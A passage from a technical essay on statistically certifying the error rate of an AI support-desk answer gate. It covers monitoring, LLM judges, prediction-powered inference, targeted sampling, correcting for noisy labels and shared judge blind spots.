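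If the company labels all 2,000 accepted answers each week, it would detect a jump in the error rate to 3 percent in about a day. If it labels only 100 a week, detection takes about two and a half weeks, and by then roughly 155 wrong answers have reached customers. Priye and colleagues found similar delays with a different monitor, which labelled 5 percent of traffic and tested two signals at 40 scheduled checks. The monitor detected a conditional shift of 2.5 percent severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3 percent of the time.

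### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate should lapse immediately when the company changes the model, prompt, score, threshold or source documents, or when it changes a policy that determines which answers are correct. It should also lapse when the monitor raises an alarm. Staff should then review the gate's answers until a fresh sample supports a new certificate.

If the mix of questions might change, the company should set a limit on that change in advance. In the warranty example, the accepted error rate stays at or below 1 percent as long as no more than 8 percent of accepted answers are to warranty questions. But this calculation assumes the error rates for both kinds of question are known. With only 60 labelled warranty answers, the company can't prove that 8 percent is safe, so it should label more before relying on that limit.

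The certificate also needs an expiry date, because the absence of an alarm from the monitor is weak evidence that nothing has changed. At 100 labels a week, the monitor takes about eight weeks on average to detect a rise in the error rate to 2 percent, and it may never detect a rise to 1.2 percent. A company that labels this few outputs should recertify every few months, and sooner if its products or policies change often. These precautions are not enough against people who choose their questions to exploit the gate, which a later section discusses.

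## Using model predictions and targeted sampling to save human labels

Certifying the support desk's gate at 1 percent can take nearly 2,000 human labels, but an AI model can check every accepted answer at little cost. A model used this way, called a *judge*, labels each output as correct or wrong and is sometimes mistaken. *Gold labels* come from a careful person or a decisive test, and we treat them as the truth. A company with few gold labels can use a judge to make its estimate from them more precise, or to decide which answers people should check.

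### Correcting the judge with gold labels

Suppose 1 percent of accepted answers are wrong, and the judge flags 90 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the correct ones. It then flags 2.88 percent of all accepted answers, so using its flag rate as the error rate would give an estimate almost three times too high.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses gold labels to estimate this bias and remove it. Let E be 1 if an answer is wrong and J be 1 if the judge flags it. With n gold-labelled answers and N others that only the judge has checked, the estimated error rate is

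r̂ = (average of J over the N answers) + (average of E − J over the n answers).

If both sets are random samples of accepted answers, the expected value of the estimate is P(J = 1) + r − P(J = 1) = r, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Mani, Xu and colleagues (*No Free Lunch*, 2026) point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

A bad judge still makes the estimate noisier. Its variance is

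Var(r̂) = Var(J)/N + Var(E − J)/n.

Judge labels cost little, so we can make N large enough that the first term is negligible. The second term depends on how often the judge and the gold label disagree. Among 1,000 gold-labelled answers, we expect the judge to miss one of the 10 errors and wrongly flag about 20 correct answers. Var(E − J) is then 0.0204, compared with 0.0099 for Var(E), which determines the precision of using gold labels alone. Using this judge therefore about doubles the variance, and the company would need about twice as many gold labels for the same precision.

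A tuned version gives the judge a weight, λ:

r̂ = (average of E over n) + λ × (average of J over N − average of J over n).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. Any λ fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, because the two averages of J have the same expected value. For large N, the variance is lowest at λ = Cov(E, J)/Var(J), which is 0.31 here. The variance is then (1 − ρ²) Var(E)/n, where ρ is the correlation between E and J. In the example, ρ² is 0.274, so using this λ saves about 27 percent of the gold labels.

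When errors are rare, ρ² is roughly the share of errors that the judge flags times the share of its flags that are actual errors, here 0.90 × 0.31 = 0.28. The second share falls as the gate improves, because errors become rarer while the judge still flags 2 percent of the correct answers. At a true error rate of 0.5 percent, the same judge saves 16 percent of the labels, and at 0.2 percent it saves only 7 percent. This is a problem for certification, because a gate needs a true error rate well below 1 percent to pass a 1 percent test with a reasonable number of labels.

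### Why most judges can't do better than halve the labels

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the ideally tuned one when the gold labels are chosen at random and the judge answers only "right" or "wrong". They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, even unlimited judge labels can replace at most half of the gold labels.

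A short argument explains this limit when errors are rare. Suppose the judge disagrees with the gold labels at least as often as the model makes an error. The judge's disagreements are missed errors and false flags, and the model's errors are either missed or caught. Missed errors count toward both totals, so there must be at least as many false flags as caught errors. At most half of the flags are therefore right, and ρ² is at most about one half.

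Dorner and colleagues considered new models that are better than the judges available to evaluate them. A gate creates the same situation even with a strong judge. If the model is right on 99 percent of accepted answers, the judge must agree with the gold labels on more than 99 percent of them to escape the limit. The judge in the example agrees on 97.9 percent. A judge that approves every answer would agree on 99 percent but provide no information.

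Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, prediction-powered inference can make each gold label worth at most 2/ε labels. To cut the number of gold labels to a fifth, the company would need a judge that is wrong on at most 0.4 percent of accepted answers, and even that might not be enough. Such a judge is most plausible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

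On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability a judge gave each answer, instead of its verdict, consistently helped, but the gain remained below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

### What tuning costs

The company doesn't know the best λ and usually has to estimate it from the same scarce gold labels. Mani and colleagues analyse a version that keeps the estimate unbiased by splitting these labels in half and using each half to set λ for the other. They derive the estimate's exact variance when judge labels are unlimited, including the variance added by errors in estimating how E and J vary together.

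In the 1 percent example, their formula implies that the penalty outweighs the gain when there are fewer than about 280 gold labels. With 150 labels, the variance is 24 percent higher than with gold labels alone. With 1,000, it is about 20 percent lower instead of 27 percent lower. Mani and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb, derived from normally distributed data, that ρ must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), which would require only 12 labels here. That is far too few when errors are rare, because 12 accepted answers will probably contain no errors with which to test whether the judge catches them.

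Fixing λ before labelling, based on records from an earlier gate, avoids the penalty. A rough guess is enough, since in the example any λ between 0 and 0.62 does better than gold labels alone.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn the variance into a planning formula. If n₀ gold labels alone would give the desired precision, the ideally tuned estimate needs

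n = ½ [ n₀ − N + √( (n₀ − N)² + 4n₀N(1 − ρ²) ) ].

For n₀ = 1,000, the example judge reduces the number of gold labels needed to 805 with 2,000 judge labels and to 745 with 10,000. No number of judge labels can reduce it below 726.

Their case studies show that model predictions save fewer labels when the outcome is rare. Detecting a one-point change in the rate of melanoma among skin images, 1.8 percent of which show the disease, would take 1,334 gold labels. The best of three classifiers reduced this only to 1,296, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.83. For two types of pancreatic cell that were about equally common, a good classifier reduced the number of labels needed from 785 to 306.

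### Upper limits from very few errors

A certificate needs an upper limit on the error rate as well as an estimate, and the normal approximation described earlier sets that limit too low when there are few errors. With 300 gold labels, no judge and δ = 5 percent, the approximation compares with the exact bound as follows.

| Errors in 300 | Normal upper limit | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
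| 1 | 0.88% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 1.44% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 1.94% | 2.56% |

A gate with a true error rate of 1 percent produces at most one error about 20 percent of the time. The normal limit is then below the true rate, so it fails four times as often as it should. Adding the judge helps, but even with the best λ known in advance and unlimited judge labels, the prediction-powered normal limit fails about 11 percent of the time.

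Einbinder and colleagues saw a similar failure in an image-classification experiment with a 15 percent error target. With 130 gold labels, the normal version exceeded the target in 18 percent of trials, above the permitted 10 percent.

They also give two versions that are valid for any sample size. The general one divides the judge-only cases into n equal blocks and pairs each block with one gold-labelled case:

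Wᵢ = (average of J in block i) + Eᵢ − Jᵢ.

The values Wᵢ are independent, have the true error rate as their mean and lie between −1 and 2, so a betting bound for graded losses applies after rescaling. But the proof doesn't hold if λ is tuned on the same data, so Einbinder and colleagues set it to 1. For the judge in the example, this choice gives the values twice the variance of gold labels alone and a range three times as wide.

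Their version for right-or-wrong labels uses the inequality

P(wrong) ≤ P(judge flags it) + P(wrong and judge misses it).

Both terms on the right are simple proportions, so the exact binomial bound applies to each, with δ split between them. However, this version doesn't correct for false flags. In the example, the right side is 2.88 + 0.10 = 2.98 percent, so no number of labels could certify an error rate of 1 percent. The inequality becomes an equality if the judge never flags a correct output, as in the image experiment, where this version beat gold labels alone when there were few labels.

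### Choosing which answers people check

The judge is much more useful for deciding where to spend the gold labels. In the example, 31 percent of flagged answers are wrong but only 0.1 percent of the others. The company can treat these as two *strata*, label a random sample from each, and compute

r̂ = 0.0288 × (error share among flagged) + 0.9712 × (error share among unflagged).

The variance is the sum of w²p(1 − p)/m over the strata, where w is a stratum's share of accepted answers, p its error rate and m its number of labels. It is lowest when m is proportional to w√(p(1 − p)). The table shows the variance for several ways of splitting 1,000 labels, as a multiple of the variance from plain random sampling.

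| Flagged / unflagged labels | Judge as described | Judge that flags at random |
|---|---|---|
| 29 / 971 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 165 / 835 | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| 300 / 700 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.23 | 1.89 |
| 900 / 100 | 1.00 | 9.43 |

Splitting the labels in proportion to traffic gives the same 27 percent gain as ideal tuning. The best split, 300 to 700, makes an estimate from 1,000 labels as precise as one from 5,000 labels on randomly sampled outputs. The limit from Dorner and colleagues assumes uniform random sampling, so this result doesn't contradict it.

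Plain sampling works better if the flags are uninformative, because targeted sampling then wastes labels on a small group whose error rate is no different from the rest. Even with the good judge, checking 900 flagged answers and only 100 others is no better than plain sampling, because 100 labels are too few to measure the rare errors among unflagged answers well.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a difficult exam by the model's stated confidence, then used 200 labels to estimate its accuracy, which was 80.5 percent. The estimate's typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.46 when the number was proportional to group size. Plain random sampling would have given about 2.8, so the equal split was worse than not grouping at all. The paper also considers using gold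 labels only to correct a judge's error rates. Under ideal conditions, this saved labels for just 6 of 56 pairs of models on that exam.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates much smaller gains from stratifying than those in the two-stratum example. Having humans review a different share of answers in each of two groups saves up to 12.9 percent of the reviews if the judge predicts human ratings far better in one group, and barely 2 percent if the difference is moderate. Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. In the two-stratum example, errors are rare, so the gold labels vary about 200 times as much among flagged answers as among the rest, and most of the gain comes from this difference.

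A more precise estimate does not always reduce the number of labels needed to certify an error rate. Suppose the gate's true error rate is 0.5 percent and the company labels 300 flagged and 1,300 unflagged answers. It could compute an exact bound for each stratum, using 0.5 percentage points of δ for the flagged answers and 4.5 for the others, and add the bounds weighted by traffic share. This plan certifies a 1 percent error rate about 75 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a plain random sample of 1,600, so nearly all of the advantage of stratifying is lost. Adding the two bounds allows for unlucky samples in both strata at once, and a single error among the unflagged answers raises the upper bound on their error rate from 0.24 to 0.37 percent. A betting bound on the weighted total needs only one margin and may keep more of the advantage.

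### Inverse-probability weights and measured savings

The company can also choose a labelling probability for each answer and weight each result by the inverse of that probability. In a pool of 20,000 accepted answers, it might label half of the 576 flagged answers and one in 28 of the others, 982 in all. Each flagged error then counts as 2 errors and each unflagged error as 28. If people find 90 flagged errors and one unflagged error, the estimated error rate is (180 + 28)/20,000, or 1.04 percent. Without the weights, it would be 91/982, or 9.3 percent.

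*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to a continuous score, so answers more likely to be wrong are more likely to be selected. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides labels among strata in proportion to their traffic and uses importance sampling within each stratum. The table shows how many random labels it took to match one targeted label in the paper's tests.

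| Data and error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains are largest at the low error rates that matter for a strict gate. On the digits, a method that updated its sampling probabilities as labels came in did better still, with each targeted label replacing 10.3 random ones. Two entries are below 1, where the method did worse than random sampling, though both differences are within the margin of error.

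A company might gain less than this. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro searched over several settings for how strongly the score should influence selection, and the table shows representative results. They also sampled from all of a classifier's outputs, but a gate has already removed the low-scoring ones. The same score will probably be worse at distinguishing the remaining errors from correct outputs, so the company may need a second signal, such as a judge. The gains are also in the accuracy of an estimate, and they could shrink for a certificate, as they did above.

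### Active inference and its robust version

*Active inference* combines the correction from prediction-powered inference with targeted sampling. Let fᵢ be the predicted chance that answer i is wrong, πᵢ the chance that the company labels it, and ξᵢ equal to 1 if it does so and 0 otherwise. For a pool of N answers the estimate is

r̂ = (1/N) Σ [ fᵢ + (Eᵢ − fᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ ].

Since ξᵢ/πᵢ averages to 1, the predictions cancel out on average and leave the true error rate. The variance is

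(1/N) × [ Var(E) + average of (E − f)²(1/π − 1) ],

so the best labelling probability is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error, E − f. If f is the true error rate of each of the two strata, this rule reproduces the 300/700 split.

Targeted sampling can go wrong when the model is confident in a wrong answer. If that answer has a one in 1,000 chance of selection, the company will usually miss the error, and when it does find it, the error counts as about 1,000 errors. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, address this by mixing the targeted probabilities with uniform ones. They estimate the size of the prediction errors, allow for that estimate being off by a limited amount, and choose the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance.

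The earlier table shows that such a hedge adds little variance when the judge is good. The 165/835 split, halfway between the best split and a proportional one, raises the variance from 0.20 to 0.23 times that of plain sampling with the good judge. With the useless judge, it reduces the loss from 35 to 13 percent.

Li and colleagues tested the method on survey data about approval of Joe Biden's political messaging. With a poorly trained prediction model, ordinary active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, while the robust version was more precise than both. On texts that GPT-4o had annotated, the robust version was essentially never worse than either alternative. But Li and colleagues' theory covers only large samples, so a certificate based on a handful of errors would still need a finite-sample bound.

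### Probably approximately correct labelling

Sometimes a company needs reliable labels for a fixed dataset rather than a certificate for future traffic. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method that keeps AI labels where the model is confident and buys expert labels for the rest. If the expert labels are correct, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

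1. Buy expert labels for a random sample of items, using inverse-probability weights if some items are more likely to be selected.
2. For each uncertainty level u, compute an upper bound, at failure probability δ, on the share of the whole dataset that would be wrong if AI labels stayed on every item with uncertainty up to u.
3. Find the lowest u at which this bound exceeds α, and buy expert labels for every item at or above it.

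Like the risk-controlling prediction sets described earlier, the method needs no correction for searching over many levels, because the share of wrong labels can only grow as the method keeps more AI labels. It can therefore choose a bad cut-off only if the bound fails at the level where that share first exceeds α. The proof needs no assumption about where the data came from, but it does not cover next month's data.

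Candès and colleagues tested the method with a target error rate of 5 percent and δ = 5 percent. On images, it avoided 60 percent of the expert labels. On three text tasks with labels from GPT-4o, it avoided between 14 and 28 percent. A fixed rule that requested expert labels whenever the model's uncertainty was at least 10 percent avoided more than 60 percent on one of these tasks, but left 10 percent of the dataset mislabeled.

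Using more than one model can save many more labels. When the task was to classify the political leaning of news articles, using GPT-4o alone saved 14 percent of the expert labels and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8 percent. A router that learned which model to use for each article saved 42 percent.

The guarantee covers the error rate of the whole dataset, so the AI labels that remain can still have a high error rate. With GPT-4o alone on the news articles, at most about 4 percent of the finished dataset was wrong in 95 percent of trials. AI labels made up only about a seventh of the dataset, so a 4 percent error rate overall means that roughly 20 to 30 percent of them were wrong.

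## Certifying against labels that are themselves wrong

So far we have treated gold labels as the truth, but a certificate only limits the rate at which the labeller would mark accepted outputs as wrong. Suppose the support desk has its judge label 1,000 accepted answers instead of using gold labels, and puts the number of flags into the exact binomial bound. The result is a valid limit on how often the judge would flag accepted answers, but not on how often those answers are wrong. The same is true when the labellers are human.

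### From flags to errors

Two numbers connect the judge's flags to the true error rate:

- the *true positive rate*, TPR, is the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags
- the *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of correct outputs that it flags.

If r is the true accepted error rate, flags on wrong outputs make up r × TPR of accepted traffic, and flags on correct outputs make up (1 − r) × FPR. Adding them gives

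observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r.

If a judge catches half of all errors and never flags a correct answer, the true error rate can be as high as 2 percent when the certified rate is 1 percent. The judge from the previous section, with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 2 percent, instead overstates the error rate when errors are this rare.

| True accepted error rate | Observed flag rate |
|---|---|
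| 0% | 2.00% |
| 0.5% | 2.44% |
| 1% | 2.88% |
| 2% | 3.76% |

This judge's false flags far outnumber the errors it misses, so an upper limit on its flag rate is also a valid upper limit on the true error rate. But even a perfect gate can't get a limit below 2 percent this way.

Solving the equation for r gives

r = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for both rates being estimates. The formula works badly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that its variance grows as 1/(TPR − FPR)², a factor of 1.3 for the judge above but 11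 for one with rates of 60 and 30 percent.

At a 1 percent target, even a company with a good judge must know the judge's FPR very precisely, because the flag rate of a gate at the limit is only 0.88 percentage points higher than that of a perfect gate. Suppose the company believes the FPR is 2 percent when it is really 1.5 percent. A gate with a true error rate of 1.5 percent then has a flag rate of 2.83 percent, and the formula gives an error rate of 0.94 percent, which is below the target. Mistakes about the TPR matter much less. For the same gate to look acceptable because of a TPR mistake alone, the true TPR would have to be about 60 percent when the company believes it is 90 percent.

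### Why measuring the judge costs more than counting errors

In the best possible case, the gate makes no errors, the company knows the TPR exactly, and it has so many judge labels that it observes a flag rate of exactly 2 percent. The company still has to rule out the possibility that the FPR is only 1.11 percent and 1 percent of accepted answers are wrong, which would produce the same flag rate.

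That takes gold-labelled correct answers, to show how often the judge flags them. With a normal approximation at δ = 5 percent, the gap of 0.88 points must be at least 1.645 standard errors:

1.645 × 0.99 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / n) ≤ 0.0088, so n ≥ 672.

With 672 correct answers, the chance of passing is only about 50 percent, because the estimated FPR comes out too low about half the time. An 80 percent chance takes roughly 1,400 correct answers. An exact binomial test on the false flags needs slightly fewer answers, somewhere between 485 and 635 for a 50 percent chance.

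Counting errors directly takes 299 gold labels, and a gate that makes no errors is certain to pass. The company in this example also no longer needs the judge once it has measured it, because its 672 gold-labelled answers contain no errors, which already gives an exact bound of 0.45 percent on the error rate.

The TPR is even harder to estimate, because only wrong outputs provide information about it. At a 1 percent error rate, about ten of 1,000 gold-labeled answers are wrong. If the judge catches nine of them, the exact lower limit on its TPR is 60.6 percent. Planning for that value instead of 90 percent shrinks the gap from 0.88 to 0.59 percentage points and raises the number of correct answers needed from 672 to about 1,500. If the gate accepts no wrong answers, its accepted answers can't be used to estimate the TPR.

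Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare diseases. *Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity* simulates COVID-19 tests that detect 97 percent of infections. At 1 percent prevalence, a study of 5,000 people includes about 50 infected people, and the lower confidence limit on the detection rate was about 91 percent, compared with more than 95 percent at 15 percent prevalence. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* simulates antibody surveys. Their estimates improved as the number of samples known to be negative rose from 100 to 1,000, and the extra samples mattered most when infection was rare.

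### Noisy hypothesis testing

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a certification test from the same equation. The test uses a small gold-labelled sample, which the judge also labels, and a large sample that only the judge labels.

1. Estimate the TPR and FPR from the gold-labelled sample.
2. Convert the target α into a target for the flag rate, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
3. Subtract a safety margin from α′.
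4. Certify the system if its observed flag rate is below the result.

At δ = 5 percent the margin is

1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ],

where N is the number of judge-only labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the gold-labelled sample. The three terms allow for chance variation in the flag rate, the estimated TPR and the estimated FPR.

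Feng and colleagues ran simulations with a 25 percent target, 100 gold labels and 10,000 judge labels. They also tested small toxic-comment classifiers and the safety of Alpaca-7B's answers, using judges of up to 70 billion parameters. Their method certified good systems more often than a test on the gold labels alone when the judge was accurate, but less often when the judge was poor. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually beat their method, and none of the practical methods matched an "oracle" test that is given the judge's true rates. With unlimited judge labels, the oracle would certify every system below the target, so the whole gap comes from having to estimate those rates.

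A 25 percent target is far easier than a 1 percent target. Feng and colleagues derive a large-sample condition under which the judge helps, and the support desk's judge meets it at a 25 percent target if the true error rate is 15 percent. At a 1 percent target and a true rate of 0.5 percent, the same judge makes the test weaker than using the gold labels alone. A judge with a TPR of 90 percent would need an FPR below about 0.22 percent to help in that case.

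### Does the guarantee hold near 1 percent?

The paper's theorem limits the chance of a false certificate to δ plus a term that shrinks with the square roots of the three sample sizes. It gives no value for that term's constant, so it doesn't establish the finite-sample control of false certificates claimed in the abstract. With ten wrong outputs in the gold-labelled sample, the extra term could be larger than δ. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be imprecise for rare failures, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as future work.

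Medical statisticians have long had trouble with such approximations. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's own normal interval performs poorly. *Improved Confidence Intervals of a Small Probability from Pooled Testing with Misclassification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) found that normal intervals for a rare disease too rarely contained the true rate, even with a fairly large number of pooled samples.

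For the support desk's judge, the test turns out to be cautious. With 672 correct gold-labelled answers, a known TPR and unlimited judge labels, it passes a gate at the 1 percent limit about 3 percent of the time. But now consider a judge that never flags a correct answer and still catches 90 percent of errors, the kind that could be useful at this target. A sample of 1,000 gold-labelled answers from a gate at the limit contains no missed error with probability

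0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37 percent.

The test then estimates the TPR as 100 percent, with no uncertainty. With unlimited judge labels, the margin is zero and the flag-rate target is 1 percent. The actual flag rate is 0.9 percent, so the gate passes. The chance of a false certificate is therefore about 37 percent, not 5 percent.

Feng and colleagues describe one false certificate caused by an overestimated FPR. The classifier's error rate was 41 percent, above the target of 30 percent. In a sample of 25 gold labels, the judge flagged all eight errors but also nine of the 17 correct outputs, for an estimated FPR of 53 percent. Three other samples of 25, with the same classifier and judge, gave estimates of 0, 8 and 16 percent. The high estimate implied many false flags, so the observed flag rate of 45 percent looked low, and the classifier passed.

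A company can build a version that is valid at any sample size by combining exact limits. The corrected error rate is highest when the flag rate is high and the TPR and FPR are both low, so the company would use an upper limit for the flag rate and lower limits for the other two, and divide δ among the three. But if the gold-labelled sample contains no wrong outputs, the lower limit on the TPR is zero, and the result does not bound the error rate.

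### Limits on how bad the judge can be

The company could save labels by assuming that the judge's error rates lie within certain limits. Feng and colleagues tried this in simulations and on their three datasets, and it helped good systems pass, especially with fewer than 50 gold labels. They warn that the test may certify bad systems if the assumed range is wrong. At error rates near 1 percent, even a small mistake in the range can cause this. Suppose the judge's FPR is 1 percent, but the company assumes it is at least 1.5 percent and uses 1.5 percent in the correction. A gate with a true error rate of 1.5 percent then gets a corrected estimate of 0.94 percent.

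In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the error rate, TPR and FPR together, choosing the values that make the observed labels most likely within set limits. The limits could come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the gold labels, as intervals with a 75 percent posterior probability of containing each rate. The method reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods. A version that treats outputs separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent.

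These are better estimates, but they can't serve as certificates. The method deliberately accepts some bias to reduce variance, and its theory covers fixed values for the judge's rates, not limits computed from the same labels. If each interval independently contains its true rate 75 percent of the time, both do so only 56 percent of the time. Shen and colleagues also show that when the fixed values are wrong, the bias remains however much data the company collects. When failures are rare, most of that bias comes from error in the FPR. At a 1 percent error rate, a one-point error in the FPR adds as much bias as a 99-point error in the TPR.

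### Shared blind spots

The judge's error rates on all drafts may not hold for the accepted answers. Suppose the company measures the judge on all 10,000 weekly drafts, which include 1,000 wrong ones, enough to estimate its error rates. It finds a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 2 percent. But the gate rejects most of the drafts with obvious mistakes. The wrong answers it accepts are those the scoring program scored as likely to be correct, and the judge may also miss them.

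Suppose 30 of the 2,000 accepted answers are wrong, a rate of 1.5 percent. Twenty of them repeat the refund rule that the company has dropped, and the judge, which also learned the old rule, approves them all. It catches nine of the other ten errors and wrongly flags 39 correct answers. The flag rate is 48/2,000, or 2.4 percent, and the correction gives

(2.4 − 2) / 0.88 = 0.45 percent.

The gate seems to be well within its target because the judge flags only 30 percent of wrong accepted answers, not 90 percent. If the judge also flags only 1 percent of correct accepted answers, because they tend to be clearly written, the flag rate falls to about 1.45 percent and the estimated error rate is negative.

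Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact bias from reusing a judge's error rates on a different population. In the terms used here, it is

[ r × (change in TPR) + (1 − r) × (change in FPR) ] / (original TPR − original FPR).

The paper cites an analysis of web-browsing agents in which one judge recognised 84 percent of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18 percent among the longest third. In the paper's own partly simulated comparison of four agents, a correction with one fixed pair of error rates was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Having people check a random sample of each agent's runs kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points.

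Judges share many mistakes with the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The overstatement is largest for models from the judge's own provider.

Using a different provider's model may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, when one is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60 percent of the time. Errors by leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of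 small open-weight models, but the small models were much less accurate.

A judge can make the same errors as the model it checks, even when the two are different kinds of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with Jev, one of the models in Brom's experiments, on grading against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. A company that used Jev's confidence as its gate score and a language model as its judge could therefore miss the errors that matter most, the confident ones that pass the gate.

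Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote can make it catch fewer errors. If the judge catches a certain kind of error 30 percent of the time, a majority of three independent attempts catches it only 22 percent of the time. Giving the judge better information is more promising. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges checked whether claims were supported by a source text. The best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 58.7 percent (guessing gives 50 percent), while the worst judge with the source reached 77.5 percent. The support desk should therefore give its judge the current refund policy, and still have people label a random sample of accepted answers. If the true error rate is 1.5 percent, a sample of 299 answers will contain no errors only about 1 percent of the time.

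### Judges that abstain

A judge can also have its own gate and give a verdict only when it is confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the judge's threshold with the exact binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing, and guarantee that its verdicts agree with the majority of human annotators at a chosen rate. To measure confidence, they show the model examples of several annotators' past choices and check how much the resulting simulated annotators agree. A small model judges first and passes cases it is unsure about to larger ones.

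One experiment tested the system on choosing the better of two summaries, with 500 labelled cases, a 90 percent agreement target and δ = 10 percent. The system gave verdicts on 55.7 percent of cases and met the target in 90.8 percent of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4, using a threshold based on its observed agreement without a bound, gave verdicts on about as many cases but met the target in only 47.5 percent of splits.

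The inequality that Einbinder and colleagues use shows what such a guarantee is worth for certifying another gate. It implies that, among the outputs that receive a verdict,

true error rate ≤ flag rate + disagreement rate.

A 10 percent disagreement rate is too high for a 1 percent target. Showing that the rate is at most 0.5 percent would help, but that takes at least 598 gold-labelled verdicts on accepted outputs, with no disagreements. Certifying the gate directly takes half as many labels. The company would also have to label the cases on which the judge abstains. This could be worthwhile only if the company reuses the judge many times on the same kind of traffic.

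Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let an uncertain judge search the web and try again before it abstains. At a 20 percent error target, one judge settled about 45 percent of its trivia cases without searching. The proof covers any fixed pair of thresholds, one for each attempt, but not the main procedure, which selects the pair that accepts the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues also report a version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With 1,000 candidate values for each threshold, there are a million pairs, and a 1 percent target would require at least 1,673 accepted verdicts without an error.

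### Automatic labels, tests and proofs

The "human" labels in such experiments often come from a program. Badshah and colleagues decide whether an answer is correct by exact match or word overlap with a reference answer, or by asking another language model. A certificate based on such *pseudo-labels* limits how often accepted answers disagree with the program. Exact match mostly produces false flags, such as rejecting "Paris, France" when the reference is "Paris". Word overlap can also miss errors. If the reference is "12 March 1997", the answer "12 May 1997" shares two words out of three and counts as correct under the usual cut-off of one half.

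Some checkers err in only one direction. A sound software test never fails a correct program, so its FPR is zero, but a wrong program may pass. The true error rate is then the observed failure rate divided by the TPR. If the tests catch 80 percent of wrong programs, certifying a true error rate of at most 1 percent requires showing a failure rate of at most 0.8 percent, which takes 373 programs without a failure instead of 299. Running the extra tests is easier than finding the TPR among accepted programs. If the gate already requires every program to pass these tests, that TPR is zero, and rerunning the tests provides no evidence about the error rate.

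Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can confirm that a formal statement is true, but a missing proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong. The translation into Lean may have failed, or the search for a proof may have run out of time. Counting every unproved answer as wrong would give a valid upper limit on the error rate if the translations were faithful, but the limit would usually be very high.

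In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that their Lean translations often misstated the original problems. With a general coding model as translator, Lean proved some answer for 28 percent of 378 competition problems, but a manual check of 45 proved statements suggested that only about 43 percent expressed the original problem. For one problem whose answer was 129, Lean had proved only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

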